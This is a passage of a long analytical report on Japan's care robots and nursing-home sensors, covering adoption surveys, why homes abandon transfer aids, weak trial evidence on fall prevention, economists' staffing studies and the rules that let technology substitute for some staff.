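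AI makes the boundary harder to judge. The health ministry's examples of AI already used in care include software that analyses residents' vital signs and rates how urgently they need medical attention. This kind of triage is much closer in purpose to diagnosis than a bed-exit alert is.

### Why existing measures left effects unverified

In its study for the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development (AMED), which funds care-robot development, the Japan Research Institute found an obstacle at each of five stages in a device's path (development, interest, selection, purchase and use). Some devices did not suit what care homes needed. At the interest stage, either nobody had verified what the devices achieved or the results had not reached buyers. Homes also struggled to choose between products, prices were high, and staff often did not know how to fit a new device into their work.

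Government schemes already addressed the other four stages. AMED funded development, and a health ministry programme matched companies with care homes' needs. Prefectural advice desks helped homes choose and use devices, and grants lowered the price. The researchers found no scheme that adequately verified and communicated the devices' effects. The health ministry studied these effects, but mainly to inform revisions of care fees. An AMED programme covered mechanical devices but not information technology, and AMED's care-robot website had too little evidence about results.

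This gap is odd for a subsidy programme that has run for ten years. By the time of the study in February 2025, nearly every prefecture had been helping homes buy these devices for more than five years.

The researchers wanted to fill the gap partly to promote adoption. They hypothesised that evidence of benefits would interest buyers and so increase sales. They wrote that every type of device should ideally have evidence, but concentrated on types for which evidence might increase sales. Someone looking for results that will attract buyers has less reason to count the falls a sensor misses. The advisory panel's ten members came from universities, a public research centre, care companies, a consultancy and industry bodies. None came from an organisation for residents or their families.

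Evidence gathered to encourage sales can still be sound if the researchers publish bad results as well as good ones. In the study, proof of safety and performance counted as evidence when a benefit depended on them. One of its examples was a before-and-after comparison in ten or more homes over at least a year, which would be much longer than the government's usual tests of two or three months.

The health ministry is running another round of tests in fiscal 2026, mostly in home-visit and day services. It planned first measurements for June and repeats in August and October, so the longest follow-up is about four months. The measures include staff time, residents' physical and mental abilities, and care records, which researchers could check for falls. The programme funding these tests has 320 million yen for the year, including money for publicity and training materials. The supplementary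 budget for adoption is 22 billion yen, almost 70 times as much, though it also helps small operators share work.

### Adoption targets and the case for speed

The health ministry wants the share of care operators that use care robots or information technology to rise from 29% in 2023 to 50% in 2026 and 90% in 2029, and to remain at least 90% in 2040. It measures progress using operators' claims for a staff-pay supplement.

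The ministry also has targets for the results of adoption, but they concern staff. It wants annual staff turnover to fall from 15.7% to 15.0% by 2029 and average overtime not to rise. Another target would loosen staffing levels in several types of home by 33.2% by 2040. None of the targets covers falls, infections or hospital admissions, so the ministry could meet them all while residents became less safe.

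The national AI robotics strategy gives a much larger number. The March 2026 version, *AIロボティクス戦略*, published by the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房), mentioned only turning the labour shortage into demand for robots. A revision dated 27 May added the goal of putting about 10 million AI robots to work in Japan by 2040. *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, promised to "vigorously promote social implementation". The goal covers 18 fields, including shipbuilding, farming and defence, so only part of the 10 million would work in care.

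The government presented an interim figure of 350,000 AI robots by 2030 in its draft growth plan on 8 December 2026, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Eyes Deploying 350,000 AI Robots by 2030* (2026). The cabinet is due to adopt the plan by the end of the year. If both figures count robots in use, the number would have to grow by about 40% a year throughout the 2030s to reach 10 million.

The health ministry's reason for hurrying is the projected shortage of care workers. It describes a vicious circle in which small operators cannot find enough staff and so run less efficiently. The ministry wants five years of intensive support up to 2029 and aims to make care work at least 20% more efficient by 2040. Researchers at the Japan Research Institute similarly wrote that the use of technology in care could not wait.

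The robotics strategy adds an industrial reason. Companies in the United States and China are investing heavily, and Japan wants more than 30% of the world market, worth 20 trillion yen in 2040. It plans to put robots to work early and use data from them to improve the AI. Better and cheaper robots should then sell more widely and produce more data. The strategy explicitly abandons the earlier approach of developing and demonstrating technology before promoting its adoption.

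This is a good argument for some tasks. A cleaning robot that fails leaves a dirty floor, and its maker may learn more from a few months in real corridors than from years in a laboratory. The argument is much weaker for a robot that lifts people, because some of the data would come from injuries.

The order of work in the government's care roadmap partly reflects this difference. The roadmap starts with serving meals, recording care data and cleaning rooms, and leaves lifting, toileting and bathing until about 2030 or later. But even the early tasks can carry serious risks. For meal service, the technical problems it lists include using face recognition to check who is taking a medicine, and a mistake could give a resident someone else's heart drug.

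The roadmap also lists unsettled questions about how to classify robots under safety standards and who is liable when one injures a resident. 内閣官房's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, the policy package for the strategy, promises that the government will set up a safety certification system and link its support measures to it. If the system is ready before lifting robots go on sale in large numbers, their makers may have to show more evidence of safety than the current grant rules specify for a bed sensor.

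## Which devices do Japanese nursing homes use?

Japanese nursing homes have mostly bought monitoring sensors, although the grant ceilings are higher for machines that lift or bathe people. Eggleston and colleagues report that 17.6% of nursing homes had a robot of any kind in 2016 and 26% in 2017. In autumn 2025 the health ministry (厚生労働省) found that 47.2% of residential and overnight services had adopted monitoring devices, up from 30.0% in fiscal 2022. These services include nursing homes, group homes for people with dementia and short-stay care. Only 15.8% had adopted transfer aids, such as lifting machines, and 2.9% had adopted communication devices, such as talking robots.

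The ministry's contractor sent the questionnaire to 19,606 providers of nearly every type of insured care, and 6,875 replied. It chose most of the 19,606 at random and added others because they claimed payments linked to technology. The adoption rates below exclude these added providers, but the abandonment rates include them, along with day centres and home-visit agencies. Providers that earn money from their devices have a reason to keep them, so abandonment is probably somewhat more common than the table suggests. The reasons for abandoning devices come from the ministry's full report.

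| Device | Residential and overnight services that had adopted it | Adopters of all types no longer using it | Most common reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-work software | 56.4% | 0.3% | Staff refused to use it |
| Monitoring devices | 47.2% | 1.8% | The residents it was for had gone |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.7% | The residents it was for had gone |
| Transfer aids | 15.8% | 18.7% | It did not have the expected effect |
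| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 11.8% | The residents it was for had gone |
| Communication devices | 2.9% | 18.8% | It did not have the expected effect |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 12.8% | It did not have the expected effect |

Some of the growth since 2022 is doubtful. Adoption of care-work software, mainly for keeping records, appears to have risen from 10.2% to 56.4% in three years, but 54% of the adopters who gave a date first bought it by 2020. The ministry must have missed many of them in 2022, most likely because the category was narrower then. The rise in monitoring devices is more believable, since 63% of adopters who gave a date bought their first one in 2021 or later.

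A home with a single monitoring device counts as an adopter. Homes with monitoring devices had 30 on average, but 41% had 15 or fewer. Only a third had enough to monitor every resident individually, so the share of residents with a device is well below the share of homes that own one.

### Why two surveys from the same autumn disagree

The Care Work Foundation's annual survey of care employers covered 8,955 establishments in October 2025. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), 66.7% of residential facilities used bed sensors daily and 9.1% used transfer aids. The bed sensor figure is well above the ministry's 47.2%, while the transfer aid figure is well below its 15.8%.

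The results for transfer aids are closer than they look. The ministry's 15.8% includes homes that had bought an aid but stopped using it. Excluding the 18.7% of those homes that had stopped leaves about 13%. About 82% of those still using transfer or mobility aids did so almost every day, which lowers the figure to 10–11%. Only 126 users answered the question about frequency, so the close match with 9.1% may be partly chance.

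For sensors, the same steps lower the ministry's figure to about 42% and widen the gap. The gap more likely comes from differing definitions of a sensor. The ministry counts only networked systems, but a manager might also count a pressure mat that sounds a buzzer as a bed sensor. Such mats would raise the foundation's figure if it included them.

The rates also depend on the mix of services surveyed. Across all types of care, the ministry found monitoring devices in only 28.1% of establishments, because hardly any day centres or home-visit agencies had them. Among residential services, about 90% of special nursing homes had at least one of the technologies in the survey, compared with 60% of dementia group homes. If the foundation's residential category contains fewer group homes than the ministry's, its rate for sensors will be higher.

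The ministry's own rate may be a little high for a similar reason. It counts all replies equally, but dementia group homes supplied only 7% of them despite making up about a quarter of residential and overnight services. Weighting each type of service by how common it is lowers the share with any listed technology from 76% to 73%. The effect on the rate for monitoring devices could be larger.

In a survey by Fukuoka Prefecture the same autumn, about 28% of providers had care robots, at least in part, but the figure rose to 73.8% when the prefecture also counted information technology. Only 16.9% of providers replied, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for Fukuoka, but both come from the same respondents, so the difference between them is due to the definition. The government's 90% national adoption target also counts both robots and information technology, so an operator could contribute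 to it by buying only record-keeping software.

### Why homes give up transfer aids but keep sensors

Homes gave up transfer aids about ten times as often as monitoring devices. The age of the equipment does not explain this, because adopters bought their first device in 2020 on average for both kinds. Adopters also spent more on monitoring devices, an average of 6.9 million yen compared with 1.7 million on transfer aids. Each monitoring device cost less, about 254,000 yen on average compared with 570,000 for a transfer aid, but homes bought many more of them.

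The number of devices may explain a small part of the difference. Adopters had 3.4 transfer aids on average, while a home with 30 sensors presumably still counts as a user if 20 of them are unused. But the most common reason for giving up a transfer aid was that it did not have the expected effect.

James Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) examines the Japanese government's efforts to develop care robots and what became of them in practice. Wright spent seven months in a care home, watching how staff worked before three robots arrived, while they were there and after they left. The robots were Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, a robotic seal that responds to people; and Pepper, a humanoid (Wright and Danely, *Relatives and Robots*). Wright describes the home's attempts to adopt them as failed.

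The home had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Almost all residents had some degree of dementia or a significant physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs. In an earlier article on the same fieldwork, Wright reports that the robots gave staff more tasks, made their work less skilled and raised the home's costs.

In a passage that appears in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, Wright writes that "the care robots themselves required care." Staff had to move the machines, clean them, start them up and put them away. They also had to watch the machines constantly during use and explain them to residents repeatedly, and in a home where most residents have dementia, they may never be able to stop explaining.

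A busy worker might leave a lifting machine in the storeroom because using it takes longer than lifting by hand. Suppose she can move a resident from bed to wheelchair by hand in two minutes, and that fetching and positioning the machine adds three. If she gets ten residents up each morning, using the machine adds half an hour and makes breakfast late, while the benefit may be a healthier back in ten years' time. Short-staffed homes have the least time to use these machines, even though they would gain the most from preventing back injuries.

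A bed sensor requires much less of the staff than a lifting machine. Once installed, it works without anyone fetching it or explaining it to the resident. False alarms can create work, but a survey would still count the sensor as in use if workers ignored them, unlike a lifting machine that nobody operates.

Wright's detailed account comes from one home, and the robots he studied did not include a bed sensor. His fieldwork also predates much of today's equipment. But managers and staff at several other Japanese homes, and people from robot companies, gave him substantial evidence that homes largely stopped using robots within a few months. He also cites research in Denmark, where care staff rejected Telenoid, a remotely operated social robot, because it took extra time.

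Despite the problems Wright found, about four in five adopters of transfer aids in the ministry's survey were still using them. *Reduction of multiple-caregiver assistance*, a 2022 study, followed 17 caregivers in a Japanese facility who used a machine called Resyone for more than 11 months. Resyone is an electric bed, half of which detaches to become a wheelchair, so staff have no separate machine to fetch. This removes some of the work that Wright saw. The study covered only one machine in one facility, so it cannot show how often other homes would keep using it, but it suggests that makers can solve part of the problem through design.

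### What prompts homes to buy

Purchases of monitoring devices most often began with a proposal from a facility manager, which 51.1% of users cited, according to the health ministry. Respondents could choose several answers, and 40.4% cited a subsidy, 33.9% a proposal from care staff, and a quarter a maker's sales pitch. Only 7.5% cited a recommendation from another home. The listed options did not include evidence that the device worked.

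Subsidies do not seem to explain why homes kept sensors and dropped transfer aids. Among users of transfer and mobility aids, 43.7% cited subsidies, about the same share as among sensor users. Care staff had proposed these aids in about half of cases, more often than they had proposed sensors, so managers' failure to consult staff is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. But the ministry asked only current users about who proposed the devices, so staff may have had less say in the purchases that failed.

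The 40.4% probably understates how many purchases involved public money. Of the 2,155 providers that had bought any of the listed technologies since fiscal 2023, 69.0% had applied for a grant, and 86% of those applicants received all or part of what they asked for. A home may well have decided to buy before it applied, in which case the grant lowered its bill but didn't prompt the purchase.

The ministry also asked 1,292 providers with none of the main care technologies why they had not bought any. These providers covered all types of care, and each could give more than one reason.

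| Reason for buying nothing | Share of providers |
|---|---|
| Purchase cost | 67.9% |
| Running costs | 48.8% |
| Need for training and changes to working methods | 36.1% |
| Difficulty choosing a suitable product | 32.1% |
| No problem that called for it | 29.3% |
| Too little data on effects to decide | 24.2% |
| Concern about the safety of residents or staff | 15.6% |

Cost was by far the most common answer, but larger grants would do little for many of these providers. Two-thirds had never applied for a grant. Half of those said they had not found any technology they wanted, 22.5% did not know about the grants, and only 11.0% said the grants were too small.

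The 24.2% who lacked data on effects may also understate how much evidence matters, because managers need evidence to judge whether a device is worth its price. A manager who knew that a monitoring device would prevent a broken hip might think the median price of 150,000 yen cheap, but one who has only a brochure to go on may answer that it costs too much.

### Can continued use show that a device helps?

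When a home stops using a device it paid for, that is fairly good evidence that the device did not suit the home's work, but weaker evidence that it could not help anyone. A mobility aid may have worked well for one resident and gone into storage when she died, and the reasons for stopping suggest that this is common. Some transfer aids might have protected workers' backs if the home had had enough staff to use them properly.

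Continued use is weak evidence that a device is safe, especially for sensors, because staff may not notice when a sensor misses something. More than a third of users had made night rounds less often, so a home may also keep its sensors because it has come to rely on them.

Many homes do not track whether their devices help. In the ministry's full report, 40.7% of adopters of monitoring devices said they did not track the effects, although only 1.2% said they had noticed no benefit. Among adopters of transfer aids, 51.3% did not track the effects. Homes must pass a before-and-after test to claim the higher rate of the productivity add-on, and only 2.8% of special nursing homes claimed it in August 2025, while 31.9% claimed the lower rate. When the ministry asked providers on the lower rate why they had not moved up, 61.6% said it was hard to buy monitoring devices for every resident, and 35.5%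 said the surveys needed to report results were a burden.

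## Do care robots help residents and staff?

Monitoring devices, the care robots that Japanese nursing homes buy most often, save night staff some time and make their shifts feel less stressful. Whether they make residents safer is much less clear. For most other care robots, there is either no evidence or only small tests and staff questionnaires. Two larger studies by economists suggest that homes with robots have more staff and keep them more easily, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the robots.

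### Japan's trials of monitoring devices

The health ministry tested monitoring devices in 155 facilities between fiscal 2020 and 2023, and the Japan Research Institute compiled the results in its 2025 review of care technology. In all four years, staff spent less time on direct care and rounds after the devices arrived. They also reported higher motivation every year, and less mental strain in three of the four. Residents' wellbeing scores rose slightly.

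The ministry took its last measurements only two or three months after installation. Wright found that homes often stopped using robots within a few months, so some of the early enthusiasm may not last. Early measurements can also make a device look worse than it is, because staff are still learning to use it. In a ministry test of voice-input software at one nursing home, daytime record-keeping rose from 58 minutes to 67 at the first follow-up, then fell to 59 at the second.

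The wellbeing scores come from the WHO-5, a five-item questionnaire about mood and energy. A slight rise could easily have causes other than the sensors. The city of Okayama used the same questionnaire when it lent devices to local care providers between 2019 and 2023, and its results ranged from no change to a slight improvement.

The health ministry (厚生労働省) used much the same design in the trials it reported in March 2026, which included ten homes testing monitoring devices at night. Researchers took measurements at each home before installation, within a month of it, and again after two to three months. In a related trial at 12 assisted-living homes, staff asked residents the wellbeing questions and recorded the answers. The ministry asked that the same worker interview each resident every time, which makes the answers more consistent. But that worker knows the device has arrived and may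 hope it works, and a resident with dementia may be easily influenced by the interviewer.

Those 12 homes took their first measurements between June and August and their last between November and January. Without a comparison group, winter flu and longer nights could hide a real benefit.

The ministry recruited homes that had registered as test sites or taken part before, and could ask industry associations and robot makers to recommend others if it needed more. It also paid to rent any new equipment and took it away afterwards. The participating homes are therefore likely to be keener on technology than most, and none had to decide whether the device was worth its price. More usefully, the ministry went back to 20 sites, mainly from earlier trials, to ask what had happened since.

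Some homes struggled to use the time they saved. One assisted-living home told the ministry that its devices had reduced night rounds, but that there was no other work to do at that hour. It planned to spend the time analysing accidents and near misses, which could well help residents, but a few minutes saved at night do not help the home get everyone up in the morning.

### Do sensors prevent falls?

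The Japan Research Institute concluded that the effect of monitoring devices on falls was unclear. The only fall results it cited came from a trial by a national association of nursing homes in 2021 and 2022. Eight homes took part, and some recorded fewer accidents at night and in the early morning.

Results like these can easily arise by chance. Suppose a home has nine falls in the three months before it installs sensors and six in the three months after, a drop of a third. Even if the sensors did nothing, a drop at least that large would happen about 30% of the time. Among eight such homes, two or three would probably report a drop that large.

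The ministry's 155 facilities could have provided much better evidence on falls. If each had started with nine falls and counted them the same way, even a 10% drop across the group would have been hard to attribute to chance. The ministry's March 2026 report gives separate results for staff time, room visits and toileting care in its night-monitoring trials, but not for falls.

Researchers elsewhere have run randomised trials of bed-exit alarms, mostly in hospitals, with disappointing results. Shorr and colleagues (*Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use to Prevent Falls in Hospitalized Patients*, 2012) randomised 16 nursing units in a US hospital that admitted more than 27,000 patients during the study. Half the units received training and support to use bed alarms. Alarm use on those units rose to 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with about 2 on the other units, but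 the researchers found no significant difference in falls, injuries or physical restraint use.

*REFINE* (Sahota et al., 2014) randomised 1,839 patients on wards for older people in a British hospital. Half had pressure sensors on their beds and chairs that alerted nurses by pager. Patients with sensors had 8.7 bedside falls per 1,000 bed-days and those without had 9.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a third fewer falls to a fifth more.

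These trials show that a sensible-sounding alarm can fail to prevent falls even when staff use it. They do not settle whether alarms work in Japanese nursing homes. Hospital patients usually leave within days or weeks, while nursing-home staff can learn over months when a particular resident tends to get up. Newer devices also detect more than a change in pressure.

One likely reason is that the alert comes too late. If a resident needs ten seconds to stand up and the nearest worker needs a minute to reach the room, the worker will often arrive after the fall. An assisted-living home in the ministry's recent trials said its AI cameras mostly detected residents who had already fallen. It asked a manufacturer to help develop one that would detect earlier signs, such as someone beginning to sit up or a light coming on.

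The same home described how sensors could prevent falls without any alert. When a worker came in on her rounds, some residents woke, got up and fell. A sensor that let her check on them from the corridor would avoid waking them.

Even a device that prevents no falls can help by shortening the time a resident spends on the floor. One assisted-living home told the Japan Research Institute that its average time to discover a fall or other problem had dropped from 23.6 minutes to 3.2. A difference of 20 minutes matters a great deal to a resident with a broken hip, but these are the home's own figures, and it is unclear how the home knew when each fall had happened.

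Better detection can also make recorded falls rise while actual falls decline. Staff in a home without sensors may never learn that a resident slipped at night and climbed back into bed, but they write the fall down once a camera films it. A trial therefore needs to count injuries such as fractures as well, because staff are likely to learn of those with or without a sensor.

Managers are more confident in care robots than the trials justify. In a survey, 73.9% of Japanese homes with monitoring devices said the devices helped prevent accidents or near misses. Many cannot have checked, since about two in five adopters do not track the effects. One manager did not know how many falls the home had, but told the Japan Research Institute that watching the footage had helped staff rearrange rooms to make them safer.

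Staff understandably believe that sensors prevent falls. A worker who answers an alert and finds a resident on the edge of the bed, about to go to the toilet, will feel that she has prevented a fall. If one in 20 of these trips would have ended in a fall, she has prevented one fall for every 20 she thinks she prevented. She is also much less likely to learn about the falls that the sensor missed.

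Managers and care workers also seem to see the benefits differently. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing-home managers in January 2020, and 72.1% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey they cite, only 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced their psychological burden, and 32% said they visited residents' rooms less often. The questions were not identical, but workers are better placed than managers to know how the robots affect them.

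### Weaker evidence for other devices

The Japan Research Institute sorted care technology into 18 categories and looked for tests of each, including tests by the manufacturers. The table covers the categories most closely related to residents' care.

| Device | Effects on staff | Effects on residents |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring devices in care facilities | Less time on care and rounds, less reported strain | Slightly better wellbeing, unclear effect on falls |
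| Monitoring devices in people's own homes | No tests found | No tests found |
| Communication robots | Less reported strain in small tests | Better mood in small tests |
| Transfer aids | Less reported strain and back pain | Comments about more time out of bed, no tests of falls |
| Toileting sensors | 3–4 minutes less daytime toileting care per worker | Less incontinence in a very small test |
| Mobility aids | Not assessed | Better muscle mass or daily functioning in a few cases, no tests of falls |
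| Bathing aids | Favourable comments | Favourable comments |
| Software that predicts falls or future care needs | No tests found | No tests found |
| Eating and nutrition aids | No tests found | No tests found |

The gap for people's own homes is worrying because help is further away. An alert in a nursing home brings someone from down the corridor, while one in a private home may have to wake a relative who lives an hour away. Many products for private homes are adapted from ones designed for institutions, so their sensors may work equally well, but the outcome depends on whether anyone can come.

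The review listed one project in a town in Mie Prefecture that used AI to find signs of frailty in people's electricity use. Its organisers reported that health improved in 39% of participants over the year. But the project also involved home visits, which might have helped without any AI, and some people would probably have improved anyway.

Results for transfer aids depend heavily on whom researchers ask. In a 2017 test of Hug, the lifting machine that Wright saw in use, 95% of 21 nursing-home workers said it lightened their work, and 76% thought it would help prevent back pain. When Nagoya tested Hug in 2020 at a facility with 33 participating staff, 18 said after three months that the physical burden had fallen, and nine said they had less back pain, which is a worthwhile result. But neither test counted sick days or injuries over several years, which would be better evidence that a machine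 protects people's backs.

Tests of toileting sensors show how much dropouts can shrink an already small study. DFree is a wearable sensor that estimates when someone needs the toilet. In a 2017 test with ten nursing-home residents, five stopped taking part, and the other five managed to use the toilet in time or keep their pads dry. In a later test with 14 people in dementia group homes, two dropped out and the remaining 12 had 32% fewer episodes of incontinence a day, which could improve their comfort and dignity. A manager deciding whether to buy the sensor would also want to know how many residents will tolerate wearing it, since half of the first group dropped out.

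Studies of residents can be even smaller. Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues (2022), in *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions*, followed three residents with severe care needs. Staff used Resyone, the bed that partly detaches to become a wheelchair, to take them to more places in and around their nursing home. The benefits reported in the title may have come from the outings, which an ordinary wheelchair might also have made possible. With three participants and no comparison group, the study could show little more than that the idea was feasible.

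There is better evidence for Paro, the robotic seal, than for most care robots. The Japanese tests in the review were small or short. In the largest, 83 residents of ten homes used Paro in 2011, and staff reported more conversation, happier faces and less wandering. This kind of test cannot show whether the robotics matter, since a soft toy or a visitor might have had the same effect.

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle et al., 2017) reports a trial of Paro, a robotic seal, in 28 Australian care facilities with 415 residents who had dementia. The researchers randomly assigned each facility to use Paro, use the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or continue usual care. Residents in the first two groups had the seal for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks. On video, those with the working robot showed more pleasure and less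 agitation than those receiving usual care. Compared with the switched-off seal, the robot was better only at holding residents' attention and getting them to talk. A standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups.

Paro therefore seems to help residents somewhat, though a cheaper toy may provide much of the same benefit. Social robots also need staff to operate them. In *Two-Year Use of Care Robot Zora in Dutch Nursing Homes*, Huisman and Kort (2019) followed a small humanoid robot that entertained residents and led exercises at 15 locations. Staff faced several barriers, including the time the robot took to start up. In a 2023 Japanese test of another exercise robot with 32 users, the company found that people grew to like the robot but found no evidence that it saved staff any work.

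### Do robots help homes keep their staff?

Robots could help residents indirectly if they make care work bearable enough for people to stay. This is hard to test because homes that buy robots differ from homes that do not. Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. The 223 with robots had 48 care workers on average, while the other 634 had 40. Homes with robots were also more likely to have a human resources manager and to be improving wages to keep staff. A simple comparison might overstate the robots' benefits by including the effects of good management, or understate them if homes buy robots because they cannot find workers.

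The researchers dealt with this by using each prefecture's planned number of subsidised robots per nursing home as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a home buys a robot but has no other connection with its staffing.

Comparing similar homes on either side of a prefectural border could show whether robots affect staffing, if one prefecture plans to subsidise many robots and the other plans none. If homes in the first prefecture end up with more staff, and the plans affect staffing only by helping homes buy robots, then the robots must have caused the difference.

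Most homes on the generous side still have no robot, so the average difference in staffing understates what a robot does for a home that has one. The researchers therefore scale it up:

Effect of having a robot = difference in staffing ÷ difference in the share of homes with a robot

Their estimates imply that one more planned robot per home raised the share of homes with a robot by about 43 percentage points and the number of care workers by about 12%. Dividing 12% by 0.43 gives 28%, the published estimate of how many more care workers a home has because of its robots. The same method gives 39% more nurses. Homes were also about 26 percentage points less likely to say keeping staff was a problem.

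The calculation relies on the assumption that the subsidy plans had no other link to staffing. Eggleston and colleagues found that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and they adjusted for wages, unemployment and the expected number of older people in 2040. The results were similar when they used the 2016 plans instead of the 2017 ones.

But a prefecture that was keen on robots may also have been good at recruiting care workers. The researchers adjusted for whether each prefecture had subsidies for securing workers, but not for how well it spent the money.

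The evidence is also weaker than the sample of 857 homes suggests, because all homes in a prefecture share the same subsidy plan, so the instrument varies across at most 47 prefectures. The researchers allowed for this in their margins of error, and the increase in care workers could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 42%.

All the data come from a single year, and the survey cannot link the same home from one year to the next, so nobody can tell whether a home's staff grew after it bought a robot. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an article from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford centre where Eggleston works, describes the study as comparing "staffing trends", but the study compared only staffing levels. The article also says the researchers could "confidently isolate" the causal effect, but the researchers call for more work on cause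 and effect.

The estimates are surprisingly large. The average home had 42 care workers, so 28% more would be about 12 extra people. Ordinary regression, which adjusts for known differences between homes but does not use the subsidy plans, gives only about 4% more care workers and 7% more nurses. It is also unclear how homes could have paid 12 more people, since they were nearly full, the government set their prices, and the study found no significant effect of robots on revenue growth.

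The type of contract explains part of this. The whole increase was among non-regular staff, who have temporary or flexible contracts and often work part-time. Their numbers roughly doubled, while the estimate for regular care workers was slightly negative and could be due to chance. The survey counted people, not hours. If a home replaces five workers on 40 hours a week with ten on 20 hours, its staff grows by five but residents get no more care. Eggleston and colleagues accept that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may be neutral.

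The retention result has a similar problem. Only about a third of homes said that keeping staff was difficult, so a drop of 26 percentage points would mean that robots ended the difficulty in most of those homes. The plausible range for the drop is 2 to 50 points, and ordinary regression gives a drop of less than 2 points, which could be due to chance.

The study is still useful evidence that early care robots did not reduce the number of people working in nursing homes, but a manager should not expect a robot to add a dozen staff. The study offers little evidence on residents, since the researchers did not measure falls, infections or bed sores. They suggest that more nurses per resident may mean better care, which is reasonable if the nurses' total hours also rose.

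### Bed sores, restraints and falls

A second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), examined outcomes for residents using surveys of Japanese homes from early 2020 and 2022. Homes with more robots used fewer physical restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers (bed sores from lying in one position for too long). In their summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers say these links were strongest for monitoring robots. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a think tank's account of the study, reports a reduction of 26% in pressure ulcers and 7% in falls at night.

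Homes with more mobility robots, which help residents with walking and other physical activities, had more falls. The robots may be unsafe, but people who walk more also have more chances to fall. Suppose a resident walks to the dining room once a day without a robot and three times with one. Even if the robot halves the risk of each walk, she will fall one and a half times as often. She might reasonably accept that in return for leaving her room more often. To judge the robot, researchers would need to count falls per walk as well as per resident, but the Japan Research Institute found no tests of mobility aids that measured falls.

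All these findings are associations. Eggleston and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the earlier study, say that its results are correlational and not necessarily causal. The two surveys took place before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed staffing, visiting and infection control at once. The researchers adjusted for COVID and for differences between homes, but they could not adjust for everything that a manager changed in those two years. For example, a manager who decides to improve care may buy sensors, retrain staff and stop using restraints in the same year.

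Monitoring devices could plausibly cause the improvements. Staff sometimes restrain a resident because they fear that no one will notice when she gets up, and a sensor gives them less reason to. If workers spend less time on rounds, they have more time to turn people who cannot turn themselves. But when Shorr and colleagues randomised hospital units, greater use of bed alarms did not reduce restraints. Hospital staff may restrain people for different reasons, but the result is a reason not to assume that sensors reduce restraint.

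The staffing figures in this study are much smaller than those based on the subsidy plans, and easier to believe: about one extra worker rather than twelve. Homes had an average of 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 3% more caregiving staff, or roughly 1.2 people. However, this study looks at how many robots homes have, while the other compares homes with and without any robot.

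The mix of staff changed too. ITIF reports that the number of full-time care workers fell by 3% even though overall employment rose. In Engineers Ireland's *Study using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention*, Lee says that robot use was associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced workers and less demand for experienced ones. This may help a home that can recruit only beginners, but it may also leave fewer night staff who know a resident well enough to notice she is ill when the sensor has not raised an alert.

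## Can sensors replace staff under Japan's rules?

Japan's rules let some homes replace a small number of staff with sensors and other technology, but few have done so. Many more have kept the same number of night staff but reduced their rounds, which requires much less proof.

The basic staffing ratio is one worker for every three residents who need care. The health ministry (厚生労働省) applies it to special nursing homes, to health facilities that help older people return home, and to assisted-living homes, which are mainly private. Nurses and care workers both count, in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one.

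A home with 60 residents therefore needs 20 full-time workers. If each works 40 hours a week, an average of 4.8 are on duty at any time, before holidays and sick leave. Nursing homes have separate minimums for night staffing.

### Night shifts

The government first let technology count towards night staffing. Homes can earn a bonus for having more night staff than the law requires, and they normally need at least one extra worker to qualify. From 2018, 0.9 of an extra worker was enough if the home had monitoring devices for at least 15% of its residents. In 2021 the government lowered that share to 10%, and reduced the extra staffing to as little as 0.6 of a worker for homes that had devices for every resident and met further conditions.

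The 2021 revision also lowered the legal minimum for night staff by a fifth in nursing homes with the right equipment. A home with 26 to 60 residents can have an average of 1.6 night workers instead of 2, and one with 81 to 100 can have 3.2 instead of 4. A home can average 1.6 by having one worker on all night and a second for 60% of it, which may leave one person responsible for 60 residents the rest of the time. If sensors alert her that two residents are getting up at once, she can only go to one of them.

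In autumn 2025 only 4.3% of eligible services used the lower night minimum, according to the health ministry's full survey report. Among those that did not, 45.0% said they did not meet the conditions and 40.3% said they did not need it. Of 45 homes that used the lower minimum and had reorganised their night shifts, 17 kept the same number of workers and gave them more time for breaks, while 15 cut staff on weeknights.

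### The 2024 exception

The idea of lowering the basic ratio came from an operator. SOMPO Care proposed in December 2021 that homes using technology well should be able to run with fewer staff, as the secretariat of the government's regulatory reform council later recounted. The exception took effect in fiscal 2024, for assisted-living homes only. It lets them have 0.9 workers for every three residents:

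Minimum staff = 0.9 × residents ÷ 3

For 60 residents that is 18 workers instead of 20. The table compares these minimums with average staffing in 2023.

| Staffing level | Residents per worker | Workers for 60 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Average special nursing home | 2.0 | 30 |
| Average assisted-living home | 2.6 | 23 |
| Ordinary legal minimum | 3.0 | 20 |
| Minimum under the exception | 3.3 | 18 |

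Two workers provide 80 hours a week, or about 11 hours a day, so the full exception is equivalent to roughly one night shift. The average assisted-living home already has three more workers than the rules require and could cut all three posts without applying for an exception.

### What a home must do to qualify

The conditions are much stricter than those for buying a sensor with a grant. The health ministry's March 2024 notice requires monitoring devices in every room, intercoms or a similar system for all care workers on a shift, and software for care records. Residents or their families must consent to the devices and can have them switched off. The home must also divide its work sensibly, for example by giving cleaning and bed-making to assistants.

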